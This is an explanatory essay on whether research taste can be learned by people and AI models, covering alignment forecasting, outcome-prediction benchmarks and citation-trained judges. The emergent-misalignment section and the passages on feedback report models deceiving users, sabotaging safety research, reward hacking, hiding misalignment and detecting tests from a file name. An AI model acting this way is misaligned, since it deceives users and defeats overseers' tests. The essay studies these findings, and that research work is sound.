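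A scientist's *Q* may partly reflect taste, even though the model assumes that every scientist draws projects from the same distribution of potential. A scientist who always picked projects with twice the usual potential would have a *Q* twice as high, because the data cannot separate better choices from better execution. *Q* could also reflect neither. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026), a study of software developers, cautions against interpreting *Q* as ability. Sinatra and colleagues do not know how far *Q* depends on a scientist's education and institution, and their mathematics would be the same if it did.

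*Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) offers an explanation for why some scientists repeatedly write highly cited papers that doesn't rely on talent. Misprints that spread from one reference list to the next suggest that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers. A model of this copying, with some additions, could also produce careers with repeated highly cited papers.

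Careers also have some structure. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) identifies periods in which a person's best works come close together, which is compatible with a constant *Q*. These periods begin unpredictably, but later research found that people tend to explore before them. This would fit a researcher who tries several directions, notices that one is going well and stays with it. Doing this requires recognising success early, which is easier than predicting it.

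### What alignment researchers failed to expect

Alignment research has produced at least one result that experts in the field did not expect. In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. The model then gave malicious advice and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

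Before revealing the result, the team asked people to predict it. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Evans said that the people in this "little survey" did not expect the result and that he knew of no theory that had predicted it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* also cites a survey of experts who failed to predict the effect, and describes it as pre-registered, meaning that the researchers committed to its design in advance.

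Asking people before they knew the result was a good precaution, since almost any result seems obvious afterward. But a survey about one famous surprise cannot show how often researchers are surprised. The team had reason to run the survey because the result was so odd, and nobody surveys experts about the many experiments that turn out as expected.

The effect also followed rules. According to Evans, it disappeared when the team trained the model on similar code without the flaws. It mostly disappeared when the user in the training examples had asked for flawed code, for instance for a computer security class. Weaker models showed much less of it with this dataset. These patterns existed before anyone had learned them. A researcher could learn them, much as Klein's nurses learned the signs of infection, and make reasonable guesses about the next dataset.

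Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested predictions of this kind on a much larger scale in *Alignment Forecasting*. They trained 17 models on 32 datasets, some harmful and some harmless, and measured 16 kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). This gave them more than 5,000 questions about whether training a given model on a given dataset would make a given behaviour clearly more common. They reserved the five strongest models, and datasets the forecasters had not seen, for the final test.

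Leading AI models did badly when Chen and colleagues simply asked them for the probability that a behaviour would increase. They scored between 0.48 and 0.65, where the score is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a case where the behaviour increased than to one where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5. Models that had to predict the effects of training on themselves did worse than chance.

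A more structured method scored 0.80. One AI model read the dataset and rated how coherently and how broadly it pushed towards bad behaviour. A simple formula then combined these ratings with how often that behaviour had appeared in earlier training runs and how often the model being trained already showed it. Formulas outperformed Meehl's clinicians in much the same way. The formula could not have worked without stable cues in the data, so at least this part of alignment research has moderate validity, even though models could not use the cues well without help.

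### Why alignment lacks safe feedback

Regular patterns are of little use to a learner who never sees the outcomes. Bowkis and colleagues begin by noting that science has survived much poor judgement. Physicists eventually gave up the aether because they kept building on their hypotheses and found out when one failed. This kind of correction works better in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, than in psychology, where they are hard to verify.

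Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers cannot rely on timely feedback for the judgement that matters most. Before deploying a new AI agent, a developer needs an overall assessment of how likely it is to be scheming, that is, covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. A physicist whose hypothesis fails can try another, but if the developer's assessment is too optimistic, they deploy a misaligned agent, and the first clear evidence of the mistake may be a catastrophe.

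The argument depends on severe failures happening without milder ones first. If misaligned models tended to fail early, visibly and without doing much harm, developers could learn from those failures as engineers learn from minor accidents.

Carlsmith's comparison with normal science suggests that alignment researchers can often get feedback from experiments, because when they dispute what one experiment means, they can test each interpretation with another. He acknowledges that feedback varies between sciences, since neuroscientists have limited experimental access to the brain and economists often cannot run controlled experiments. But access can improve. For example, some ideas about deceptive AI were purely theoretical until models became capable enough for researchers to test them.

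The history of emergent misalignment supports him. The original experiment was artificial, so it was fair to doubt whether it mattered. Evans recounts that researchers at Anthropic then made it more realistic. They put a Claude model through something close to the company's normal training in coding, but included tasks on which it could cheat. The model learned to cheat and became misaligned more generally. When they used it in a real codebase to help with safety research, it tried to sabotage the work. Later, some models that Anthropic had built to answer every request, for use in internal testing, turned out to be somewhat misaligned unintentionally. A researcher who chose this direction in early 2025 had good evidence by mid-2026, without a catastrophe, that it was worth pursuing.

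However, these models made little effort to hide. Evans describes one that wrote in its reasoning that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible, and that it would tell the user something more acceptable. He thinks reading a model's reasoning is currently a useful way to catch misalignment, but is unsure how reliable it will remain. Bowkis and colleagues also observe that current misalignment is often easy to catch because models state their intentions or deceive people in obvious ways. A model that could conceal its aims would be more dangerous and would give researchers less feedback.

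Attempts to fix the problem can make the feedback worse. Chen and colleagues warn that a developer who keeps applying safety training after each failed test may teach the model to pass those tests, or even to hide its misalignment. Observed deception could then fall because the model has become honest or because it has become better at deceiving. This is a wicked environment in Hogarth's sense, because the developer gets plenty of feedback but can still draw the wrong lesson from it.

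Proxies can also mislead when no model is hiding anything. Chen and colleagues used their forecasting method to find and remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, a real collection of training conversations. In most cases, models trained on the remaining data chose bad answers to multiple-choice questions less often than models trained on all of it. But in open-ended conversations, they showed little advantage. A researcher who ran only the multiple-choice test would have trusted the method too much.

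Carlsmith therefore seems right that alignment researchers can learn a lot from experiments, and Bowkis and colleagues seem right that the most important outcome is missing. How much taste researchers can learn from the visible failures of today's models depends largely on how well those failures predict the hidden failures of later models. If they predict them poorly, a researcher could build an excellent record on current models and still choose badly for future ones.

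### How researchers try to learn taste

Neel Nanda, who leads research at Google DeepMind on the internal workings of models, compares learning research taste to training a neural network, which needs both data and feedback. Researchers may find out within hours whether their choice of the next experiment was sensible, but they may wait months to find out whether their choice of project was, and the project's outcome will still depend partly on luck. Nanda advises learning more from each case, for example by predicting what a mentor will say before asking.

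Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who works in the same area, suggests an exercise with a similar purpose. The researcher writes down a list of ideas and asks a mentor to rate each one from one to ten. They can then discuss the ideas they disagree about, and the researcher gets feedback on many possible projects without carrying them out.

Both methods replace the outcome of a project with an experienced person's opinion of it. This works well if the mentor has real taste, because the student can learn in an afternoon what took the mentor years. But a student who learns to predict the mentor perfectly will also learn the mentor's mistakes. The mentor's own taste in research directions presumably came from a much smaller number of slow and ambiguous cases, or from an earlier mentor.

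The difference in how quickly feedback arrives is a reason to expect fractionated expertise, meaning skill at some parts of the job but not others. An alignment researcher gets quick feedback on many small decisions about experiments, but may have chosen only five or ten research directions. Someone with a deserved reputation for running good experiments may still trust their intuitions about directions as much as their intuitions about experiments.

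### Four choices compared

Kahneman and Klein's conditions hold better for some choices than for others. The ratings below are rough estimates for four choices an alignment team might face.

| Choice | Validity | Delay of feedback | Misleading feedback | Similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A training fix scored by benchmarks | High for the score, moderate for real behaviour | Hours or days | Moderate | Thousands |
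| An interpretability method | Moderate | Weeks for a first test, years for lasting value | Moderate to high | Dozens |
| The design of a deception test | Low to moderate | Immediate for the score, perhaps endless for the truth | High | Few |
| Which future failure to prepare for | Low or unknown | Years, or never | High | Very few |

**A training fix.** Suppose a team is choosing between two ways of making a model less sycophantic. In one of Chen and colleagues' questions, a user asks whether putting all their savings into high-risk investments is "a bold and smart move", and the sycophantic answer is to agree enthusiastically. A program can ask the model 200 such questions 20 times each and measure how often it gives the sycophantic answer. The team could try both fixes and know by the end of the week which scored better. The rating for misleading feedback is only moderate because the team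 can check the result with a different kind of test, as Chen and colleagues did with open-ended conversations.

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a model does by studying the computations inside it. They can get some feedback quickly. For example, Evans describes research that found a pattern of activity associated with malicious behaviour, which people could turn up or down. If the behaviour changes when they do, that is good evidence that the pattern matters. But a team choosing between two methods mostly needs to know whether each method will work on larger models, and whether an explanation that fits the examples its discoverers looked at also fits other situations. These things take much longer to learn.

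A deception test gives its designer a score immediately, but the score doesn't show whether the test is any good. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py". A model that can see the file name may work out that it is being tested and behave well. The designer then gets a reassuring result and no sign of the mistake. To learn from experience, the designer would need to find out later which of the models that passed were deceptive, but a successful deceiver would stay undetected.

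Choosing to work on a possible future failure most resembles the long-range political forecasts in Tetlock's early research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), on AI agents that train other models to behave better, notes that some failures have no benchmark, perhaps because they are new in the most advanced models or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. A team could spend three years preparing for a failure that never happens and be unable to tell whether its work prevented the failure or the failure would not have happened anyway. A list of likely failures drawn up in 2024 would probably have left out emergent misalignment.

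Regular patterns and timely feedback become scarcer as a decision becomes more like choosing a research direction. Choosing a training fix is similar to choosing an experiment, and a competent researcher could become good at it within a few years. Deciding which future failure to prepare for can determine what a whole team works on, but experience gives researchers very little basis for confidence in their judgment about it.

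A team can sometimes break a hard choice into several easier questions. It might ask whether a suspected failure appears in a small model, whether it becomes more common in larger ones, and whether existing safety training removes it. The team could answer each question within weeks, and a researcher could record predictions about the answers. The team would still have to judge what the answers imply for a model that nobody has built, but it would have better evidence than a general impression of the field.

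### What changes when the judge is a model

A model could get far more practice than any person. A human researcher might choose a few dozen projects in a lifetime, while a developer could train a model on the records of many thousands. Where experiments need few resources, AI agents could run new ones to create more cases. This would help most with choices such as the training fix, where more cases provide more outcomes to learn from.

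Practice with known outcomes does not guarantee much improvement. Chen and colleagues also trained an open model directly on their forecasting questions, using results from weaker models. It scored 0.68, compared with 0.65 for the best leading model without such training and 0.80 for the structured method. A larger model or more data might do better, but this evidence suggests that how a forecaster breaks the problem down matters a good deal.

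A model could also be more consistent than a group of reviewers. About half of the variation in NeurIPS scores came from individual opinions. A model trained on thousands of reviews could learn the judgments reviewers share and filter out those opinions, much as Goldberg's formulas removed the psychologists' inconsistency. But the shared judgments may not be worth much, because among accepted papers, even the average of several reviewers' scores had no detectable correlation with later citations. A model that imitated reviewers perfectly would probably help a team discard weak proposals, but might be little use for finding the best one.

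Neither advantage supplies the missing outcomes. A model can read every paper on deception tests and still not know which of the models that passed were deceptive, because nobody knows. If the feedback is biased, more practice will reinforce the model's bias, and its mistakes will tend to be the ones that human reviewers also miss. A model trained on a hundred thousand misleading cases could also have high measured accuracy, and so lack even the reason for some modesty that a human researcher with little experience of choosing directions has.

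Bowkis and colleagues consider getting around the problem by training models on related tasks that have known answers, in the hope that the skill carries over. For example, a model could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests before researchers ask it to design a new one. To predict the results well, it might have to learn a lot about what makes models behave honestly. But it would learn only how models behave in those tests, so if the tests are poor measures of honesty, the model could become very good at predicting their results and still design a bad test.

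## Learning from the results of experiments

Most machine learning papers report how several methods scored on the same benchmarks. These results provide plenty of data for training a model to predict which of two ideas with the same goal will score better. Because the labels come from experiments rather than opinions of the ideas, the model doesn't simply learn what reviewers like.

### Two ideas and a recorded winner

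*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for this task. Each example contains a research goal, defined by a set of benchmarks, and descriptions of two competing ideas. The judge must predict which idea wins on more of the benchmarks. For instance, two jailbreaking methods (ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse) might be compared on how often their attacks succeed.

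The examples come from papers at leading conferences on language processing, machine learning, computer vision and robotics. A language model extracted the goal, the ideas and the scores from each paper, then summarised each idea without its results. Papers often give brief, and perhaps unfair, descriptions of the older methods they compare against, so the summaries of those methods came from the papers that introduced them. Wen and colleagues paired ideas only within a paper, because different papers may use different data or settings. They dropped ties and any pair compared on fewer than three benchmarks.

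This left 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. At least one idea in every test pair appeared after June 1st, 2024, when the training data for their main model, GPT-4.1, ends. Sixteen students checked the test pairs against the papers, and over four rounds of cross-checking, the rate of wrong labels they found fell from 11% to 2.5%. The most common mistake was about whether a higher or lower score was better. For example, a high attack success rate is a good result in a paper proposing an attack but a bad one in a paper proposing a defence.

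The finished system combines a retrieval agent with a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned (trained further) on the 6,000 pairs. At least one of the ideas in each pair is new, so the agent can't look up the answer. Instead, it breaks the new idea into components, searches for earlier papers on them, and discards the irrelevant ones. Accuracy depended on how the agent read the papers. On 600 test pairs, GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning got 42.0% right unaided, 38.8% with the abstracts of the retrieved papers, and 53.0% with summaries of the full papers.

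Fine-tuning helped far more, raising accuracy on the full test set from 51.9% to 77%. Training the model to write out its reasoning before answering removed the gain, probably because the reasoning examples came from the untrained model and were often unsound. The older GPT-3.5 improved only from 45.0% to 53.7% with the same training, which suggests that the pairs contain no trivial trick for a model to learn.

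Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models, including OpenAI's o3, as no better than random guessing. This may slightly understate the models' ability, because they asked about each pair twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and gave credit only if both answers were right. A model that guessed at random each time would score ½ × ½, or 25%, while one that picked the same idea in both orders, but did so no better than chance, would score 50%. An untrained model at 52% might therefore have some ability to pick the better idea but lose points through inconsistency.

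### Experts, shortcuts and unpublished projects

To compare the system with people, Wen and colleagues picked 45 difficult pairs from language processing and recruited 25 researchers, five for each of five topics. The majority vote of each topic's researchers was right on 48.9% of the pairs overall, and the system was right on 64.4%. Counting only the best researcher on each topic, picked with hindsight, raised the human score to 60%.

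The experts had very little shared judgement for a majority vote to draw on. Individuals agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if five people tossed coins. The scoring rule favoured the experts, who had to be right only once per pair, but the system beat the majority vote by just seven pairs out of 45. The study is better evidence that experts find this task very hard than that the system is much better at it.

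A model could score well by using shortcuts, such as always preferring the longer or newer idea. Wen and colleagues found that the system had a slight bias towards longer ideas and was little affected by which idea was newer. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not make the system prefer them. The researchers then had a language model propose further shortcuts and tested 289 of them. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when the shortcut favoured the winning idea and 68.5% when it favoured the losing one. The system seems to use such cues to some extent, especially a preference for complex or specialised ideas, but does not seem to depend on them.

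The final test used 35 new, unpublished ideas, about half of them written by an AI agent. Researchers had implemented each idea, and Wen and colleagues compared it with its baseline, the existing method it was meant to improve on. After excluding ties, the system was right on 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

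### A smaller model trained on leaderboards

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) obtained similar accuracy with a much smaller model. They took their ideas from leaderboards, which are public rankings of methods on a benchmark, and asked about one benchmark at a time. They rescaled the scores on each leaderboard and kept pairs of ideas whose scores differed by roughly one, two or three standard deviations. This gave 11,488 pairs, all from language processing.

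Qwen3-8B, an open model small enough for many university groups to train, scored about 20% before training, under the same rule that it must answer correctly in both orders. After fine-tuning on the recorded winners, it scored 77.1%, while GPT-5, without this training, scored 61.1%. The trained model did worse on close pairs (71%) than on pairs with a wider gap (about 85%).

Mule and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the model to explain each choice before giving it. A correct answer earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 3, with small adjustments for format and none for the quality of the explanation. One version scored 72.7% but repeated the same few sentences before answering. Another sometimes justified its choice by calling an idea more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates. So correct predictions can come with reasons that would be no use to a researcher.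 A version first trained on explanations taken from papers wrote coherent ones and scored 71.4%.

The skill also transferred unevenly. On leaderboards outside language processing, such as those for speech synthesis and predicting molecular properties, the versions trained on winners scored between 41% and 49%, about the same as GPT-5's 46%. On Wen and colleagues' test pairs, the best version scored 67.5%, compared with 77% for their own system. The main test was easier in one respect, because its ideas came from the same years as the training ideas and largely from the same leaderboards. A model could do well on it by learning which families of methods had succeeded in that period, without being able to predict what would succeed next. Mule and colleagues acknowledge that their data inherits errors from the leaderboards, and that they have not measured whether their judge would help filter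 ideas in practice.

### How well current models predict results

Leading models can now make useful predictions without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, started from working solutions to eight public machine learning competitions and had models propose changes to them. They asked for half the changes to improve the score and half to worsen it, which gave them plenty of failures to test on. They then gave five models the current score, the idea and the code for 269 changes, and had them predict the new scores.

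| Model | Right direction | *R*² | Expected share of the best idea's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 36% |

*R*² is the squared correlation between predicted and actual changes. The last column is its square root. Under a simple statistical model, this is the share of the best available gain that a team would get, on average, by running only the idea the AI model ranked first. A team that could run only one of many possible experiments would therefore benefit considerably from asking Opus 5.5 which one to run.

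The models' accuracy varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an *R*² of 0.94 on classifying toxic comments and 0.39 on identifying dog breeds, while GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.81 to 0.02. All five models also underestimated large changes, which are the ones a researcher most wants to find. The models may have predicted the direction of some changes correctly by recognising which ideas had been proposed to lower the score, though Bansal and colleagues had asked for plausible proposals, not sabotage.

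Jaffe and Sherburn ran a similar test with 1,173 experiments from their study of experiment design. A simple baseline is to predict that each experiment will score the same as the one before it. The best models' errors were about halfway between that baseline's errors and the lowest possible given the random variation between runs.

Models are much better at ranking untried changes when they can read the results of related experiments. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 records of real experiments on training and running language models. Giving models records from the same setting raised the average correlation between their rankings and the true ranking from 0.51 to 0.77. In one setting where the researchers compared 13 models, the weakest model with records beat the strongest without them. More reasoning time helped only slightly.

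This fits Kahneman and Klein's account of intuition as something people learn from many cases with feedback. It is less encouraging for choosing a new research direction, because there are no records for a direction that nobody has tried. Records from other settings did raise the average from 0.63 to 0.73, but all of those settings involved pretraining small language models.

Results from other models can also mislead. A simple method that averaged the most similar past cases predicted that a variant of the Muon training algorithm would improve the model Nanochat, because such variants had usually helped other models. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the change made it worse. A language model given no records of past cases predicted the result almost exactly.

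### What happens to ideas when people carry them out

Expert ratings of ideas are much cheaper to collect than experimental results. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether such ratings predict how well the ideas do in experiments. They randomly assigned an idea for a new way of prompting language models to each of 43 researchers. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written the other 19. Each researcher spent about 100 hours carrying out the idea and writing a short paper. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from then scored the projects out of 10, as other reviewers had scored the ideas before anyone carried them out.

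| Ideas written by | Overall, idea only | Overall, after execution | Effectiveness, idea only | Effectiveness, after execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | 5.38 | 3.41 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Human experts | 4.60 | 3.97 | 4.83 | 4.78 |

The agent's ideas started with a significant advantage but finished slightly behind. There were so few projects that the final difference could be due to chance.

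Reviewers who saw only the ideas often assumed that the method would work and asked how interesting it would be if it did. Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. In six projects, the researcher replaced the agent's proposed study with human raters with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving out those six projects did not change the result.

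Models have improved a lot since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a current model's ideas might drop less in score after execution. The finding about reviewers is probably less dated. Their scores before execution were mostly only weakly correlated with their scores afterwards, and the agent's ideas that they rated more exciting beforehand tended to be rated less exciting afterwards. This is a strong reason to train reward models on results, where they are available, rather than on ratings of ideas that haven't been tested.

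### Training a model to propose better ideas

A model that judges ideas well may still propose poor ones. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the proposals directly in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. They built a system that turns a written idea into code, runs the experiment and returns a score, then used the score as the reward for training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. One of the two tasks was to train a small language model as well as possible in 25 minutes. Each round of the Qwen model's training tested 128 ideas, each on eight processors.

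Training improved the average idea but not the best idea in each round. Two simple changes to the standard recipe made up 51 of the 128 ideas in the first round and 119 by the end. Ideas whose code failed to run received no reward, and ideas that followed longer reasoning failed more often, so the model learned to reason less and propose ideas that were unlikely to fail. Rewarding the average result encouraged this caution, but research often depends on a few excellent ideas. Leading models without this training did find much better methods when they could see earlier results and try again.

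Cost is another obstacle. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, calculate that a typical course of reinforcement learning would need results for 25,600 proposals. At 45 processor-hours each, the experiments would take 1,152,000 processor-hours and cost more than $16 million. They therefore used a language model as the reward model, which read 100 records of real experiments and predicted how much each new proposal would help.

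The danger of this shortcut is easy to see if one splits the real gain into two parts:

average real gain = average predicted gain + average (real gain − predicted gain)

Training raises only the predicted gain, so the model being trained can earn more reward by finding proposals that the predictor overrates. This happened when the predictor kept the same records throughout training, and its rankings of new proposals eventually became worse than random. Lin and colleagues addressed this by pausing training at intervals, running the proposals that the predictor rated highest, and adding the results to its records.

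Training worked with this correction. On held-out tasks, the untrained model's average proposal increased the target model's prediction error by 7.9 units, while the trained model's average proposal reduced it by 17.1. The average proposal from OpenAI's much larger GPT-6-sol reduced it by 6.5. The best of four proposals reduced the error by 23.4 units after training, up from 11.4 before, so the model had not just become cautious. Lin and colleagues probably prevented that by giving a bonus for unusual proposals and penalising repeats.

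### The failures that papers leave out

In Lin and colleagues' main tests, about 70% of the untrained model's proposals made the target model worse. Such failures are common in research but rarely appear in published papers, because researchers who try several variants mostly write about the one that worked. This publication bias affects any judge that learns from papers.

Both ideas in each of Wen and colleagues' pairs come from the results of a published paper. Usually one is the paper's new method and the other is an established method that the paper claims to beat. The established method is typically there because it did well in an earlier paper, so even the losing ideas in the training data are fairly good. Like the hiring manager in Hogarth and colleagues' example, a judge trained on such pairs learns only from selected cases. It learns to separate a good idea from a slightly better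 one, and may be poorly prepared for an agent's raw proposals, most of which would fail.

Selection can also distort the labels. Researchers have a motive to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, so some recorded wins reflect tuning rather than the quality of the idea. And because a paper's own method usually wins, a judge could do well by identifying the newer idea. The system was about as accurate when the older idea had won as when the newer one had, which counts against this explanation. But the models trained by Mule and colleagues mostly did favour newer ideas on the easiest pairs.

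It is hard to say how much accuracy depends on this bias. Wen and colleagues' system scored 77% on published pairs but 63.6% on the unpublished projects, which had results available whether or not the idea worked. But it also scored only 64.4% on the difficult published pairs from language processing, so the subject matter might explain the whole difference.

The obvious remedy for publication bias is to record every experiment, including the failures. Wang and colleagues' data comes from experimental runs rather than papers, and took about 172,000 processor-hours to produce. AI companies presumably hold much larger private records of the same kind. Money can therefore solve publication bias for work that a program can run and score automatically. The bias is harder to fix when a team abandons a two-year project without writing anything down.

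### What a score leaves out

Very little of this evidence concerns alignment. The closest test is Chen and colleagues' forecasting benchmark, on which unaided leading models did little better than chance. Only six of the 43 projects in Si, Hashimoto and Yang's study were about safety. Wen and colleagues included alignment among the five topics in their comparison with experts, but each topic had at most a dozen pairs, too few for a separate score to mean much.

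*Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a related test on four alignment papers. Each model saw a paper's main finding and had up to 64 attempts to guess which further experiments the researchers had run. Between them, the models guessed all eight hidden experiments from one paper but only two of seven from a paper on conditional misalignment. The newer Claude Fable 5 did no better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on any of the four papers. However, a guess counted as correct even if the model expected the opposite result, and a good experiment that the researchers had not run received no credit. The test therefore measures how predictable the researchers' choices were, and four papers are too few to rank the models.

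Even a perfect predictor of scores would have only part of research taste, because someone has already chosen the goal in every example it learns from. A model might learn which of two defences will block more jailbreaks on a benchmark without learning whether the benchmark's attacks resemble those that real attackers will use, or whether jailbreaks are worth the team's time. If the metric is poor, the predictor will still recommend whatever scores well on it.

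Jaffe and Sherburn found some evidence that models rely on being given a metric. For four of their tasks, the researchers hid the scoring function and gave the model only a general description of the goal. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert baseline to 0.54 times, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. Neither drop was statistically significant with only four tasks, and the experts had not faced the harder version. Both models usually responded by building their own tests, but the older model's tests often predicted the real score poorly.

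A team choosing between the supervision project and the deception project would face a larger version of this problem. A model trained on experimental results could help the team choose between two ways of supervising a stronger model, since both can be scored by the percentage of the performance gap they recover. But the two projects share no benchmark, so no experiment can show which is better. Practice on smaller choices might still make a model better at choosing between projects, but we could not tell whether it had from how accurately the model predicts scores.

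## Learning from citations and from what a field publishes next

A developer can use citation counts to rank any two papers, even ones that share no benchmark, and databases already hold these counts for millions of papers. The developer could therefore train a model on citations to make comparisons that no experiment can settle. Or it could reward a model for proposing ideas that researchers later publish. Both methods treat what researchers later do as evidence of which ideas were good.

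### Training a judge on citation counts

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact, and measures a paper's impact by its expected total number of citations. Its method, reinforcement learning from community feedback, trains two models. Scientific Judge learns to predict which of two papers has more citations, then serves as the reward model for Scientific Thinker, which learns to propose ideas.

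Older papers have had longer to collect citations, and researchers in some fields cite more than those in others. To reduce the effect of these differences, Tong and colleagues paired papers from the same subject category and similar dates, drawing on 2.1 million papers posted on the public archive arXiv through 2024. They kept a pair only if the citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count, so a pair with 20 and 12 citations would qualify but one with 40 and 30 would not. This gave them 720,341 pairs, of which 83% came from physics and about 10% from computer science.

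For each pair, the model reads the two titles, abstracts and dates, writes out its reasoning and picks a paper. It does this eight times, and each answer earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training algorithm then converts these rewards into advantages, which determine how strongly it reinforces or discourages each answer:

advantage = (reward − average of the eight rewards) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

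If six of the eight answers are right, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 0.58, and each wrong one about −1.73. Rare mistakes therefore produce large corrections, and the model learns nothing from pairs it always gets right.

Tong and colleagues tested the judge on held-out pairs with wider citation gaps, of at least 32 citations and at least half the higher count. As in Wen and colleagues' test, an answer counted as correct only if it was right with the pair shown in both orders. The table gives the accuracy of their 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the last two rows, the right answer was the paper with higher review scores or more online attention, rather than more citations.

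| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 held-out pairs | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Biology papers from another archive | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Review scores at a machine learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% on the held-out pairs without this training. The trained judge beat it by only 11 pairs in 1,000, which could easily be chance. On the computer science pairs, the closest to alignment, GPT-5.4 Thinking led by 87.5% to 83.5%. The training therefore brought a fairly small model up to the level of a leading one, which had presumably already learned a good deal from researchers' papers about what they cite.

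Training raised accuracy from 69.6% to 81.4% even on pairs of papers posted after the release of the original Qwen model. That model could not have learned from these papers, so memory of them does not explain the improvement.

The judge might also have learned to recognise well-known laboratories or fashionable topics. To check this, Tong and colleagues collected 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer science faculty member and came from the same category and quarter of the year. They also collected 245 pairs whose titles and abstracts scored as closely similar on a numerical measure. On both sets, training improved the 4-billion- and 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points. The judge has therefore learned something beyond the author's reputation and the broad topic. But papers by the same professor can still differ in their co-authors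 and publicity, and papers on similar topics can differ in how fashionable their methods are.

### What the judge can see

Research taste means judging an idea before the work is done, but Scientific Judge takes abstracts as input, and abstracts usually report results. A paper reporting a large improvement will probably attract more citations than one reporting a small improvement, and predicting this takes little taste.

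In an earlier test, *TastyBench* (2025), Parv Mahajan and two colleagues selected 38 papers from early 2024 on using reinforcement learning to improve models' reasoning. A model summarised each paper's core idea but left out the results, and other models compared the summaries in pairs. The researchers then compared the resulting ranking with the papers' citation velocity, the rate at which they collected citations over their first 15 months.

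Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were poor at predicting this ranking. They did no better when told that only citation velocity mattered, and longer summaries of the methods helped little. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could read each paper's full introduction and methods, which often discuss the results, the correlation between its ranking and the true one was 0.525.

This suggests that much of Scientific Judge's accuracy may depend on seeing how the work turned out. The evidence is weak because the test used few papers, all on one narrow subject and all with at least 20 citations. Newer models might also do better. No one tested how well human researchers could rank the same summaries, so the task may just be very hard. Tong and colleagues could settle the question with little work by removing the results from their own abstracts and testing the judge again.

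### Rewarding ideas by tournament

Nobody can count the citations of a paper that doesn't exist, so Tong and colleagues had Scientific Judge compare Scientific Thinker's ideas with one another. The Thinker read the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and wrote the titles and abstracts of several possible follow-up papers. The judge compared every idea with every other, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won:

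*r*ᵢ = (1 / (*G* − 1)) × Σ *s*(*i*, *j*), summed over all the other ideas *j*

*G* is the number of ideas, and *s*(*i*, *j*) is 1 if the judge prefers idea *i* to idea *j* and 0 otherwise. Four ideas need six comparisons. Suppose the judge prefers A to all the others, B to C and D, and C to D. The earlier formula then turns the rewards into advantages.

| Idea | Wins against | Reward | Advantage |
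|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | 3/3 = 1.00 | +1.34 |
| B | C, D | 2/3 = 0.67 | +0.45 |
| C | D | 1/3 = 0.33 | −0.45 |
| D | none | 0/3 = 0.00 | −1.34 |

The training algorithm makes ideas like A more likely and ideas like D less likely. In the actual training, each group had eight ideas and needed 28 comparisons.

Ranking ideas this way avoids scoring each idea on its own, which is harder than comparing two. But the average reward in every group is one half, because each comparison has exactly one winner. Four worthless ideas get the same average reward as four excellent ones, so the rewards cannot show whether the ideas are improving.

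Tong and colleagues used a panel of three other models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to judge the ideas. On 200 papers that were not in the Thinker's training data, the panel preferred the trained 30-billion-parameter model's idea to the untrained version's 81.5% of the time. Against ideas from the three panel models, the Thinker's average win rate rose from 30.3% to 54.2%.

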